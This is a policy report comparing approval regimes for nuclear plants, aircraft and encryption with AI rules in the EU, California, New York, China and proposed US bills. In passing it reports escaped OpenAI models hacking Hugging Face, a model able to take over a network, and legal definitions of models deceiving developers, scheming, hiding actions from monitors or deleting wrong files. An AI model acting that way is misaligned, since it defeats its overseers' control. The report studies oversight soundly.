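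The licence fees are small compared with the cost of building a reactor, and regulation may have had its largest effect on that construction cost. In *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction*, Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020) examined 107 American plants and found that costs more than doubled each time the country's total nuclear capacity doubled. Repeating a design didn't help, as the first plant was the cheapest for three of the four standard designs they examined.

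Between 1976 and 1987, 72% of the increase came from indirect costs such as engineering services, supervision and temporary buildings, rather than from the price of hardware. According to a 1988 government cost database, the causes were rapid growth in safety rules, repeated design changes to meet them, work that crews had to redo, and the resulting low morale.

Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus compared nuclear plants that were under construction at the time of the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island with plants finished before it. The plants under construction had a median cost, excluding interest, 2.8 times as high and took 2.2 times as long to build. AEI, a think tank that favours free markets, cites the comparison and attributes the increases to new requirements that forced builders to redesign and redo finished work.

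Researchers disagree about how much of the overall rise in reactor costs was caused by regulation. The Breakthrough Institute's *It's the Regulation, Stupid* treats regulation as the main cause and accuses progressive supporters of nuclear power of denying it. *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors*, also from the institute, uses data from seven countries to argue that costs don't have to rise, since cost trends differed under different national policies.

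Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), in *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"*, reject that reading of the data. They object that it leaves out interest, which matters a great deal for a project that takes ten years. They add that costs fell in the modern era only in South Korea, according to unaudited figures from the country's own utility. They accept that Three Mile Island raised costs, partly through regulation, but point out that 40% of American reactor cancellations came before the accident, when the industry already had serious economic problems.

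Eash-Gates and colleagues tried to measure the regulators' share of the cost increase for one part of a plant, the containment building. They attributed about 30% of the increase from 1976 to 2017 to safety staff and procedures interfering with work on site. The building's direct costs were only 3% to 4% of a plant's total, so this is not the share for nuclear power as a whole, though people sometimes quote it that way. Even for the building, 30% is probably too low, because safety goals influenced redesigns that the researchers counted separately. On the other hand, a survey of workers traced 27% of their unproductive time to missing materials and tools, which is mostly a management problem.

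So regulation was a substantial cause, but nobody has a reliable figure for its share. There is better evidence that new requirements are most expensive when they arrive halfway through a project. President Trump addressed this in Executive Order 14300, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025), which directs the commission to strictly limit the design changes it demands once construction is under way. The order also calls for a decision on new reactors within 18 months and a cap on hourly fees so that the commission can't earn more by taking longer.

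The reform itself has been slow. In March 2026 the commission published a new licensing framework, which the American Action Forum describes as its first comprehensive overhaul since 1989. The fee caps took effect in August, but the commission left the fixed deadlines for a later rule. The order called for all the final rules by 23 November 2026, but Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026) lists the radiation protection rule for 17 February 2027.

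### Aircraft certification: the manufacturer checks its own work

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has some of the most exact safety standards of any regulator. A failure that could destroy an airliner must be "extremely improbable", which FAA guidance defines as about one per billion flight hours. Nobody can test that directly, because by the 3/n rule a test would need three billion flight hours without a failure. Engineers instead decide how serious each failure would be, then calculate its probability from the known failure rates of parts.

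Checking all these calculations takes far more engineers than the FAA has, so the agency authorises some of a manufacturer's own employees, whom the manufacturer pays, to check compliance on its behalf. In March 2019 Daniel Elwell, then the FAA's acting head, told senators that the FAA would need about 10,000 more staff and $1.8 billion to do all the work itself.

By then the system had failed. The FAA had certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017, about five years after Boeing applied. The aircraft had larger engines, which tended to push its nose up in some manoeuvres, so Boeing added software called MCAS to push it down. MCAS relied on a single sensor. Early in the design it could move the horizontal part of the tail by 0.6 degrees at a time. Boeing later raised this to 2.5 degrees, and key FAA officials didn't know how powerful the software had become.

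Boeing rated an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major", two levels below "catastrophic", because it assumed pilots would correct it within seconds. Investigators for the House transportation committee reported in 2020 that one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012 and had called the result catastrophic. Boeing didn't tell the FAA about this. It also persuaded the agency to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

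Faulty sensor readings set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and on an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. The FAA grounded the MAX for 20 months. By January 2020, Boeing expected the grounding to cost it more than $18 billion, about ten times the sum Elwell had mentioned.

Delegation made the mistakes harder to catch, though it was not their only cause. The people checking Boeing's work depended on Boeing for their careers, and 39% of respondents to a 2016 company survey reported feeling possible "undue pressure". The FAA also had to rely on what Boeing told it when deciding what to delegate. Officials who thought MCAS was a minor feature had no reason to review it themselves.

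In December 2020 Congress kept delegation but tightened the rules for it. Manufacturers must now disclose safety-critical information, including changes to systems like MCAS. For new and critical features, the FAA must check the assumptions about how pilots will react before it can delegate the approval. Certification has since slowed. Boeing first flew a smaller version, the MAX 7, in March 2018, and it was still uncertified at the end of 2025, partly because of a problem with its engine anti-icing system.

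Government testers of AI models also depend on what the developer tells them, and a developer may judge its own safeguards, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra. An independent verifier would avoid having employees review their own employer, but would still depend on what the developer discloses. The MCAS case suggests that a developer that changes a model or its safeguards after the test should have to tell the reviewer, who then decides whether the earlier result still holds.

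### What carries over to AI

The biggest obstacle to copying these systems is how quickly AI models go out of date. A successful drug usually sells for more than a decade after it reaches the market, so a ten-month review is short by comparison. A ten-month review of Mythos starting in April 2026 would have ended in February 2027, after Anthropic had released Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2. Of the five systems, only the encryption rule and the CFIUS declaration, at 30 days each, come close to a workable length.

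The FDA's early meetings are a better model for AI review than its timetable, because they take place while the company is still developing the product. A developer could agree with the reviewer during training on which tests to run and how much effort to put into them, and would then lose little time at the end.

The short lifetimes of AI models make it easier to apply one lesson from nuclear power, which is to freeze the requirements when construction starts. A reactor built this way could open with safety rules that are ten years old. Training a model takes months, so a government could promise not to change the tests for a model already in training, and the rules would still be fairly recent at release. The promise would need an exception for a serious danger that nobody knew about when training began.

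AI models are also harder to judge because people use them for almost everything. The FDA weighs a drug's benefits against its risks for a particular disease, and it can accept severe side effects in a cancer drug that it would reject in a headache pill. A model that writes software, tutors children and finds security flaws has no single benefit to weigh. A reviewer can more realistically examine a few named dangers, as BIS does with encryption, and leave the rest to ordinary law. A reviewer could still limit access in a way similar to a prescription, for example by approving Fable for the public and Mythos only for vetted partners.

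Measurement is a deeper problem. The encryption limits are clear because key length and data rate are exact properties of a product. The FAA's one-in-a-billion standard works when engineers are honest about their assumptions, because they know how often parts fail. Nobody has comparable failure rates for a language model's safeguards. Training compute can be measured almost as exactly as key length, but it is only a proxy for danger, so it is better suited to deciding which models to review than which to release.

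Finally, regulators of physical products can correct a mistaken approval, as the FAA did when it grounded the MAX three days after the second crash. Regulators can also act after release on a model that runs on the developer's servers, so it is reasonable to keep the review before release short and rely partly on monitoring afterwards. They can't recall an open-weight model once copies have spread, as happened with the encryption program PGP. Its author, Phil Zimmermann, released it in 1991, and copies soon spread abroad despite export controls. His supporters later printed the source code as a book, which they could export legally, and volunteers in Europe scanned it back into a computer. The government investigated Zimmermann for three years before dropping the case, and by then people anywhere in the world could get the program.

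## How clear and how heavy are existing AI rules in Europe, California and China?

The European Union, California and China all now require AI developers to manage risks. In the EU and California, developers of the most capable models write their own safety rules and can release a model without approval. In China, a company must test a public chatbot against fixed pass marks and complete a filing with the internet regulator before launch. The Chinese rules are the most precise, but they mostly concern what a chatbot says. The European and Californian rules address catastrophes and leave developers to propose how much risk is acceptable.

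### The European Union: duties without an approval step

The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025. Every developer of such a model must document it and have a copyright policy. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think tank's comparison of frontier AI rules, lists four more duties for developers of models with systemic risk: evaluating the model, assessing and reducing its risks, reporting serious incidents, and protecting it against cyberattack. A model belongs to this category if it exceeds the EU's compute threshold or if the European AI Office designates it.

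A developer must also notify the European Commission, which runs the AI Office, when it knows it is developing one of these models. The notice gives officials early warning, but the developer doesn't have to wait for a reply before it trains or releases the model.

The Act states these duties broadly and leaves the details to the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. The Code is voluntary, and its signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* Its safety and security chapter calls for each company to write a framework for handling severe risks. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows what one might look like.

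The developer must examine four risks for every covered model: hacking, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of human control, and harmful manipulation of people. It adds any other risks that the model's abilities suggest. For each risk, it defines tiers of danger based on what a model can do and describes the safeguards each tier requires. At least one tier must be beyond what its current models can do. The developer then tests the model, decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and reports to the AI Office before putting the model on the market. For its most capable models, it repeats the full assessment at least every six months, unless nothing relevant has changed or a stronger model is due within a month.

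The Code specifies the four categories but leaves companies to define the tiers. In METR's example, a model reaches the hacking threshold when it can solve, half the time, challenges that would take a typical human expert eight hours. METR points out that the Code doesn't prescribe this threshold and that the safeguards in its example may not be sufficient. One company could adopt this threshold while another chose 80% reliability on 40-hour challenges, so the same model might need strict safeguards at the first company but not at the second. Developers therefore know which questions they have to answer, and when, but not which answers the AI Office will accept.

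The Code also calls for outside evaluators unless a developer's model is similar to one already considered safe enough or the developer can't find suitable experts. CSIS reports that companies thought the requirement went beyond the Act, while Yoshua Bengio, the AI researcher who chaired the working group on reducing risks, insisted that companies shouldn't "grade their own homework". The exception for similar models keeps the burden down for minor releases, but the one for a lack of experts is harder to defend because good evaluators are scarcest for the newest dangers.

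### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties applied for a year before the Commission could enforce them. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand documents, get access to a model for testing, and order a developer to reduce a risk. It can also impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm newsletter WSGR Data Advisor (2026). The 3% is the higher figure for any company with turnover above €500 million. Lawfare adds that the office can commission independent evaluations that include access to source code.

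The office can also require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, so the EU can block models even though it has no approval step. A developer can release a model believing it has complied with the law, then learn that the office considers its framework inadequate.

The Commission has tried to make this less likely. It says its "first tool of choice" is "technical compliance dialogues", in which its staff discuss a company's practices with the company. It had already held these dialogues during the year before enforcement began. A developer will therefore probably hear about a problem before it faces a penalty. But officials could change this policy, and a company learns little from its rivals' dialogues with the Commission.

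According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), a panel of 60 independent experts advises the AI Office, and Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, is the office's lead scientific adviser. Employees of AI companies can report violations through a secure whistleblower tool, and firms that build products on another company's model can file complaints through a separate channel.

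The EU amended the AI Act in 2026 through a law known as the AI Omnibus. According to the European Commission, the Omnibus postponed the rules on high-risk AI systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. It also banned, from 2 December 2026, AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent. The AI Office's powers over general-purpose models still started on the original date.

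### California: a developer's own promises

California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026, according to Cal OES, the state emergency services office that receives reports under the law. Large developers must publish and follow a framework for handling catastrophic risks, and must report serious incidents. A risk is catastrophic if it could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage. The state can fine a company up to $1 million per violation, but the law gives it no power to stop a release.

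The law is very clear in one respect, because a developer that has written its own standard should know whether it has met it. But the law also gives companies a reason to write vague standards. If a company promises 300 hours of testing by outside experts and stops at 200, it has broken its promise, but it is much harder to catch if it promised only "appropriate" testing.

Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) rates the law, SB 53, "vague" on safety, accountability and governance, and "partial" on security and transparency. It notes that the law neither prohibits the deployment of any model nor requires an independent audit. California's politicians had considered stronger provisions and rejected them, so the ratings reflect political choices as well as drafting. According to CSIS, legislators added a requirement in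 July 2025 that developers hire an outside evaluator, then removed it before the final vote. Developers now only have to disclose whether they used one.

The weakest part of California's SB 53 is its means of checking whether companies comply. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the state has no systematic way to find out whether a company is following its framework, and has to rely on the press, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The group wants stronger federal rules, but it also quotes Gavin Newsom, the governor who signed the bill, saying that it "does a little, not enough".

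The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (Singer and colleagues, 2026), published in November, is more sympathetic. It starts from the dilemma that regulating AI early may lock in rules that don't work, while waiting may expose the public to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to produce the missing evidence. Companies have most of the expertise, so the law relies on them to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence behind them, while government bodies check what they say.

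Singer and colleagues found that, ten months after the law took effect, California had yet to settle how detailed a framework must be, which companies the law should cover, and how officials should sort incident reports. Developers need the first two answers to comply. The study also concludes that the state must build up its capacity to evaluate models and ensure it gets enough information about serious incidents. Some contributors have since moved to organisations with a stake in the answers, including Anthropic and Cal OES.

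### When an incident counts

Developers in California have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. According to KPMG, the main cases include unauthorised access to a model's weights that leads to death or injury, a catastrophic risk that materialises, and a model that deceives its developer to get around controls.

These definitions help explain why the state decided that it didn't have to be told about the hack of Hugging Face by OpenAI's escaped models. A break-in that kills nobody and costs far less than $1 billion doesn't fit the first two cases. The wording was clear enough to apply, but narrow. Scott Wiener, the law's author, blames the narrowing and told Pho that Newsom should have accepted the original bill. The EU's Code sets a lower threshold for reporting, with deadlines of two days for a serious disruption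 of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death.

Developers also can't learn much from each other's cases, because SB 53, as Counsel Stack reproduces it, exempts incident reports from California's public records law. The exemption protects trade secrets and details of unpatched flaws, but companies also need to know how officials interpret borderline cases. The state could publish short, anonymous summaries that leave out the trade secrets and the details of flaws.

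### New York, Illinois and California's next steps

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025. The legislature had first passed a broader version, but the final text adopts California's compute and revenue thresholds. The Carnegie Endowment described it as harmonising with SB 53 instead of adding to a patchwork of state laws. The remaining differences affect how quickly developers must act and how the rules can change:

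| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Time to report an incident | 15 days | 72 hours, once the developer has a reasonable belief that one occurred |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $3 million for repeat violations |
| Who can update the rules | Legislature, on officials' recommendations | Regulator, by making rules |
| Registration | None | Developers file details such as who owns them |
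| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No |

Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) lists most of these differences. A company operating in both states will probably follow the 72-hour deadline everywhere, so the second law adds less work than it might seem to. New York's power to make rules could matter more, because its regulator can clarify a vague term without a new statute but can also add requirements faster than California can.

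Illinois has gone further. Its governor signed an AI safety law in July 2026, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly digest from the Chinese law firm Merits & Tree. CSIS lists independent evaluation as a firm obligation in the law.

*California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) describes a new law, SB 813, under which the state will accredit private auditors. Developers don't have to hire one, but a court may consider an audit if someone sues over harm that a model caused. The criteria for accrediting auditors are due by May 2027. In September 2026, Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend, by 16 November, whether to make independent checks compulsory, place auditors inside companies, require kill switches and widen incident reporting. Moses notes that California law still sets no standard that a model must meet before release.

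### China: a filing before launch

China's Interim Measures govern generative AI services offered to the public. Only services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people must be filed, but that description is broad enough to cover most public chatbots. The provider must assess the service's safety and file it with the local office of the internet regulator. An app that only calls an already filed model goes through a lighter registration. A company can't launch its service until the filing is complete, so in practice a filing works much like a licence, although Chinese law distinguishes the two.

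The current test is a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on 1 November 2025. It is formally a recommended standard, but its introduction links it directly to filing. CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026), an English translation, sets out the numbers:

| What the company tests | Smallest question bank | Sample checked by hand | Result needed |
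|---|---|---|---|
| Whether answers are safe | 2,000 questions | 1,000 | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | Refuses at most 5% |
| Training data, for each type such as text or images | | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |

Software must also check another 1,000 answers, of which 90% must again pass, and a tenth of the training data, of which 98% must pass. The company may not use a data source with more than 5% illegal or "unhealthy" content. It must update the question banks every month and its list of at least 10,000 forbidden keywords every week. A service that misses any required result fails that part of the assessment.

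A developer can run these tests itself and calculate its chance of passing. A model that refuses 95% of all the questions it should refuse would pass a 300-question sample only a little over half the time, because the result depends partly on which questions are drawn. A model with an overall rate of 97% would pass about 98% of the time. Developers can't calculate their chances this way under the American framework or the EU's Code.

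The two-sided refusal test is a good idea because a model that refused everything sensitive would pass the first half but fail the second, which includes questions about China's political system, history and national heroes. A standard for safeguards against hacking could also test for both too little and too much refusal. When Anthropic added a classifier to Fable 5 in June, for example, nobody had said how much harmless coding work it was allowed to interrupt.

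### What the Chinese numbers measure

The standard lists 31 risks in five groups. The first group covers content that violates "socialist core values", such as incitement to subvert state power, separatism, terrorism and pornography. The others cover discrimination, commercial violations such as copyright infringement, violations of people's rights, and answers too inaccurate or unreliable for sensitive uses such as medical information. The standard does not explicitly list help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. An examiner might fit such help under "endangering national security" or "other content prohibited by laws", but the standard has no test of whether a model can break into a network on its own.

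The standard tests whether a model's text contains forbidden content, not whether the model has dangerous capabilities. GPT-6 Astra could presumably learn to answer all 2,000 questions without producing forbidden content and still be able to take over the Zero Energy network.

The pass marks would also be far too low for catastrophic risks. A refusal rate of 95% lets through one forbidden request in 20, which may be tolerable for insults but not for instructions to make a pathogen. The 90% mark is an average over all 31 risks, so good results on some can hide complete failure on others. The question bank needs only 20 questions on each of 14 risks. A random sample of 1,000 from a bank of 2,000 would include about ten of those 20, and a model that failed all ten would lose one percentage point.

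The company also writes the questions. The minimum numbers for each risk add up to 1,130, so the company can choose what the other 870 are about. Two services that both score 92% may have been tested on questions of very different difficulty. Regulators and outside evaluators can also use the standard, and a company can't be sure their questions will resemble its own.

The Chinese system is precise about what it measures, but it doesn't measure the dangers that led the United States to hold back models in 2026. Numerical standards may still work for serious dangers, but the Chinese case shows that a regulator can specify an exact percentage long before it has a good test.

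### Time to release

In February 2026 Beijing's government announced that filing there now took two months on average, after officials began guiding companies one by one, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). The city had filed 216 models by then. Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide* (2026) puts the city's share at about 30% of the national total, so the two-month average covers a large part of the system, though probably one of the better-staffed parts.

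Two months is twice the American window of 30 days, but a Chinese company may not face that wait for every new version. Under the standard, companies should repeat the safety assessment in-house after an important update. If regulators accept that assessment, it would be much faster than a new filing.

Many services have reached the market despite the wait. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) reports that 446 services completed national filing in 2025, bringing the total to 748. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026) adds 48 for January and February, and a later notice from the same source adds 72 for March and April, for a total of 868. But Merits & Tree reports that regulators had dealt with more than 14,000 non-compliant AI products in the first phase of a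 2026 campaign. CSET doubts that officials can enforce the standard's stricter parts, given how fiercely Chinese companies compete and how quickly they update their models.

Europe has no official waiting period for new models, but opponents of its rules often say that the rules keep new models out. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* checked this against 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Companies delayed or withheld 11% of releases in the EU and 7% in the UK, relative to the United States. Meta did so most often, delaying or withholding about 26% of its releases in the EU.

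GovAI tentatively attributed 56 of the 68 cases to regulation, mainly data protection law, which restricts training on personal data. It found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed anything. But the evidence on the Act is limited, because its rules for general-purpose models covered only the last ten months of the data and the AI Office couldn't yet enforce them. Still, companies delayed no public release in either market in the first five months of 2026. GovAI suggests that American national security measures may now restrict Europeans' access to frontier models more than European regulation does.

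The EU had more delays than the UK, although their data protection laws are broadly similar. GovAI thinks this is probably because EU regulators enforced the law more aggressively and took longer to explain how it applied to language models. If so, uncertainty about the rules, rather than the rules themselves, caused a good part of the burden. John Lidiard, who co-wrote the study, told Euronews (2026) that policymakers should weigh such delays when they design AI regulation.

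### Predictability and cost

| | European Union | California | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a developer must do before release | Notify the Commission, assess the model, report to the AI Office | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Test the service and complete a filing |
| Who sets the acceptable level of risk | The developer, subject to challenge by the AI Office | The developer | The national standard |
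| What it can't predict | Whether the AI Office will accept its tiers and safeguards | How much detail its framework needs | Which questions officials will ask |
| Official wait before release | None | None | About two months on average in Beijing |
| Compliance cost | No data | No data | No data |

No reliable figures exist for what developers spend on complying with any of these regimes. The maximum fines show only what breaking the rules could cost. The number of models covered gives a rough idea of how widely the burden falls. CSIS cites May 2026 estimates that three models exceed California's compute threshold and about 15 more fall between that and the EU's lower one, although outsiders' estimates of training compute are often wrong.

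California's law probably adds little direct cost for a company that already had a safety policy, since most of the work is publishing the policy and following it. Illinois's outside evaluations will cost more. If they resemble the lowest level of audit described earlier, each might cost $300,000 to $600,000. KPMG's comparison of the state laws also lists a fee that charges large developers a proportional share of a state's administrative costs, so the amount will depend on how many officials the state hires and how many companies share the cost.

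The Chinese tests should be cheap to run. For a text-only service, the manual checks in the table cover 5,600 items. If we assume, for illustration, that each item takes two minutes, one person could finish in less than five weeks and a team of ten in about half a week. Preparing the question banks and cleaning the training data would take longer, but for a company with a competitive model, two months without sales would probably cost more than all the testing and preparation.

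The European rules are likely to be the most expensive of the three for a frontier developer, because they require serious testing for four kinds of danger, outside evaluators in many cases, and a new assessment every six months. The company can do most of that work during training, and the law doesn't require it to wait for an official's approval afterward.

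## How narrowly can a power to block a model be drawn?

The US government showed in June 2026 that it can already block a model. Its export-control directive against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had few limits and no end date. Congress could write a narrower power into law by limiting it in four ways:

- by risk, so that officials may act only against listed dangers or above a certain scale of harm;
- by developer, so that it applies only to companies above a threshold of size or training compute;
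- by remedy, so that officials restrict particular users or features before they stop a model altogether;
- by duration, so that an order expires unless officials justify it again.

These limits can partly make up for one another. A vague mandate does less damage if every order ends after three days, but if orders have no end date, officials need narrowly defined grounds for issuing them. Some proposals let officials act only on the findings of whoever tests the model, so the choice of tester also matters.

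### Anthropic's four risks

Dario Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* appeared on 10 June, two days before the directive. He wants the government to be able to block or reverse the release of a model that fails safety tests, much as the Federal Aviation Administration can with aircraft. The power would cover only four risks: hacking, biological weapons, loss of human control over AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three. He also asks for protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

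Anthropic (2026) set out the details in its Advanced AI Framework. A developer would be covered if it trains models with more than 10^25 operations and either earns over $500 million a year from AI or spends over $1 billion a year on AI research. It would have to hire an evaluator with no financial interest in the company to review its risk reports. A government agency could then act on any of four grounds:

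- the developer hasn't published the required documents or completed the evaluation;
- the evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest;
- the evaluator had too little time or access;
- the developer's own assessment or the evaluator's found a significant risk of catastrophe, even with safeguards on.

A developer can largely check the first three grounds for itself. The fourth requires judgement, but Anthropic suggests that the agency could be barred from relying on its own view of the risk. That would protect companies from a hostile official, but it would also leave the agency unable to act on a danger that its own analysts found and that the developer and the evaluator had both missed.

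Anthropic offers this restriction as one of several options. Another would make the agency go to court for every remedy, with provisional measures for emergencies. A third would require the agency to hold models of equal capability to the same standard and ignore anything unrelated to their capabilities and test records. Under that rule, the Commerce Department would have had to explain why it restricted Fable 5 but left GPT-5.5 on sale.

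The remedies are broader than the list of risks suggests. The agency could stop a developer from deploying any more covered models until it corrects a violation. A company that published a risk report late might therefore have to hold back its next model, even a harmless one. This would give developers a strong incentive to file on time, but the penalty would depend little on how dangerous the model is.

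### The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders

Under the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), developers can release models without approval, but the Secretary of Commerce can suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The harm must be more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model must contribute to it by giving weapons help that isn't publicly available, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping its developer's or user's control.

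The word "imminent" limits the power less than it seems to. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" chance of catastrophic harm, and an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending". Read literally, the risk has to exist now, but the harm can be years away. A court might read the term more strictly, but the drafters could settle the matter by requiring the harm itself to be imminent.

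The bill also excludes information that people can find in similar form elsewhere, unless the other source is another foundation model. In June, Anthropic defended Fable 5 by saying that weaker models could find the same flaws. That defence wouldn't fit this exclusion, but the company could still have argued that help from a rival's product was "publicly available", which is a separate ground for exclusion from the definition.

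An order can apply to particular users, purposes or channels of access, or only while certain safeguards are missing. The Secretary doesn't have to choose the mildest order that would work, but must lift any part of an order that is no longer needed. Ignoring an order can cost a company up to $10 million a day, and anyone who does so wilfully faces up to ten years in prison.

A provisional order lasts at most 45 days. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it without limit but must make a new finding each time. A model could be off the market for 135 days before the first renewal, longer than the 120-day lead in the earlier example of delay. The 18-day dispute over Fable 5 would have fitted within a provisional order, which a court ordinarily couldn't review until a final order followed.

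Unless the Secretary decides otherwise, an order also covers modified versions of the model and any later model trained in substantial part on its outputs. This stops a developer from evading an order by renaming a model. But developers often use one model's outputs to train the next, so an order against one model could also delay its successor.

The bill tries to stop officials from going around these limits. Its emergency orders would be the only way the federal government, including the president, could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. But if officials gave a lesser reason, such as keeping a useful hacking tool from foreign rivals, this clause wouldn't apply and they could still use export controls. The protection is therefore weakest in cases like Fable 5, where the reported flaw may have been minor. Extending the clause to any restriction based on a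 model's capabilities would close this gap but would also remove export controls that Congress might want to keep.

The power to make rules is easier to limit, and Rep. Trahan's office calls it "narrow". A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have 180 days to write three sets of rules, covering the minimum contents of a developer's safety framework, the licensing of verifiers, and which changes to a model or framework count as significant. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that this is a lot of work for an official who would also have to set up incident reporting and receive the companies' reports and audits. If the office missed its deadlines, developers would have to wait for the rules meant to clarify their duties.

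### Independent verifiers

The FRONTIER Act leaves most of the examination to independent verifiers, private organisations that the Commerce Department would license. Applicants for a licence must submit their benchmarks and methods for approval and show that they are independent of the AI industry. Each very large developer must hire a verifier and give it access to staff, systems and unredacted records. The verifier reports to the developer and the department at the same time, at least every six months. It can recommend changes but can't block a model. If it finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the Secretary within 72 hours.

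Verifiers would judge whether a developer reduces a model's catastrophic risk enough for the expected benefits to outweigh it. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing $1 billion in damage. The expected loss is $10 million, and the benefits of a popular product could easily exceed that, so the verifier could find the risk acceptable. The Secretary doesn't have to consider benefits, so the Secretary could treat the same 1% chance as a "material" risk and order the model suspended even after the verifier had accepted it.

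Third Way objects that the bill never requires anyone, public or private, to decide before release whether a model should be blocked. Third Way also expects private verifiers to find it harder than a government agency would to get classified information. But it sees an advantage in keeping routine judgements away from the White House, and cites Dean Ball's argument that private verifiers could balance oversight with commercial pressures.

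The developer would choose and pay its own verifier. The bill's main safeguard against leniency is that a verifier can lose its licence if models it has verified turn out not to be safe enough, unless it had identified the problem and the developer failed to fix it. The bill also protects verifiers from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe. This might persuade more firms to become verifiers despite the risk, but it also removes a reason for them to be careful.

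Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, would rely on verifiers much less. In its *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, government examiners would do all the testing at first because no healthy market of verifiers exists yet. Verifiers could later check whether developers follow their own safety frameworks, but only the government would judge whether those frameworks are good enough. Developers would pay fees into a fund run by the regulator, and no verifier could get more than a set share of its revenue from one developer. Eventually each developer would have two verifiers for each type of risk, one it chose and one the government assigned. ARI would also reduce verifiers' legal protection as the public came to depend on them more.

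ARI proposes that the regulator investigate any marked difference between two verifiers' assessments. Using two verifiers would cost more than using one, but it would make lenient assessments easier to spot. Anthropic proposes a cheaper alternative in which the government rates evaluators and randomly assigns good ones to developers.

The FRONTIER Act also would not require verifiers right away. It gives the department 180 days to write the licensing rules, and very large developers then have a year from the first licence to hire a verifier. Even if the department issued that licence on the day the rules were due, developers could wait until about 18 months after the bill became law. The Secretary's emergency power has no such delay, so it would exist for more than a year before anyone had to supply the independent evidence.

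### The other bills in Congress

US Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released *The Great American AI Act* as a discussion draft on 4 June 2026. Its first title covers frontier models, and later parts cover subjects such as international standards and research funding. The FRONTIER Act grew out of this broader plan, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026).

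The FRONTIER Act leaves out the draft's protections for whistleblowers. *Congress moves at tech pace* calls this odd, because the Act creates a confidential channel for reporting incidents but doesn't protect the jobs of employees who use it. Employees may be the only people outside management who know what an unreleased model has done, so the omission makes the power to restrict internal use harder to apply.

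Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. The bill would give the Energy Department 90 days to start testing models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and a developer that refused to take part couldn't deploy its model. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, the tests would look for loss of control, use as a weapon by foreign adversaries, threats to critical infrastructure, "scheming behavior", and serious erosion of civil liberties and competition.

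This bill has the broadest list of risks of any of the bills. Testers can try to find out whether a model schemes against its developer, but the model's effect on competition depends on prices, contracts and rivals. The bill is clearer about what would stop a release, because a developer can easily tell whether it has taken part in the programme.

The US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would require large companies to keep the technical ability to shut down their AI systems. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to use that ability only after a "covered incident" outside testing. The order would have to be proportionate, and could range from suspending one account or pattern of use to shutting down the whole system. The Office of Rep. Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill* quotes supporters who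 argue that no law now guarantees companies can stop a malfunctioning system, and that companies able to do so will win customers' trust.

Some covered incidents are serious, such as unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in economic damage. But an incident can also be covered without causing any harm, if a system hides an action from a monitor or pursues a goal its developer or operator didn't intend. A coding agent that deleted the wrong files to finish a task might qualify. The bill also sets no expiry date for shutdown orders, so keeping the power narrow depends mostly on the proportionality requirement.

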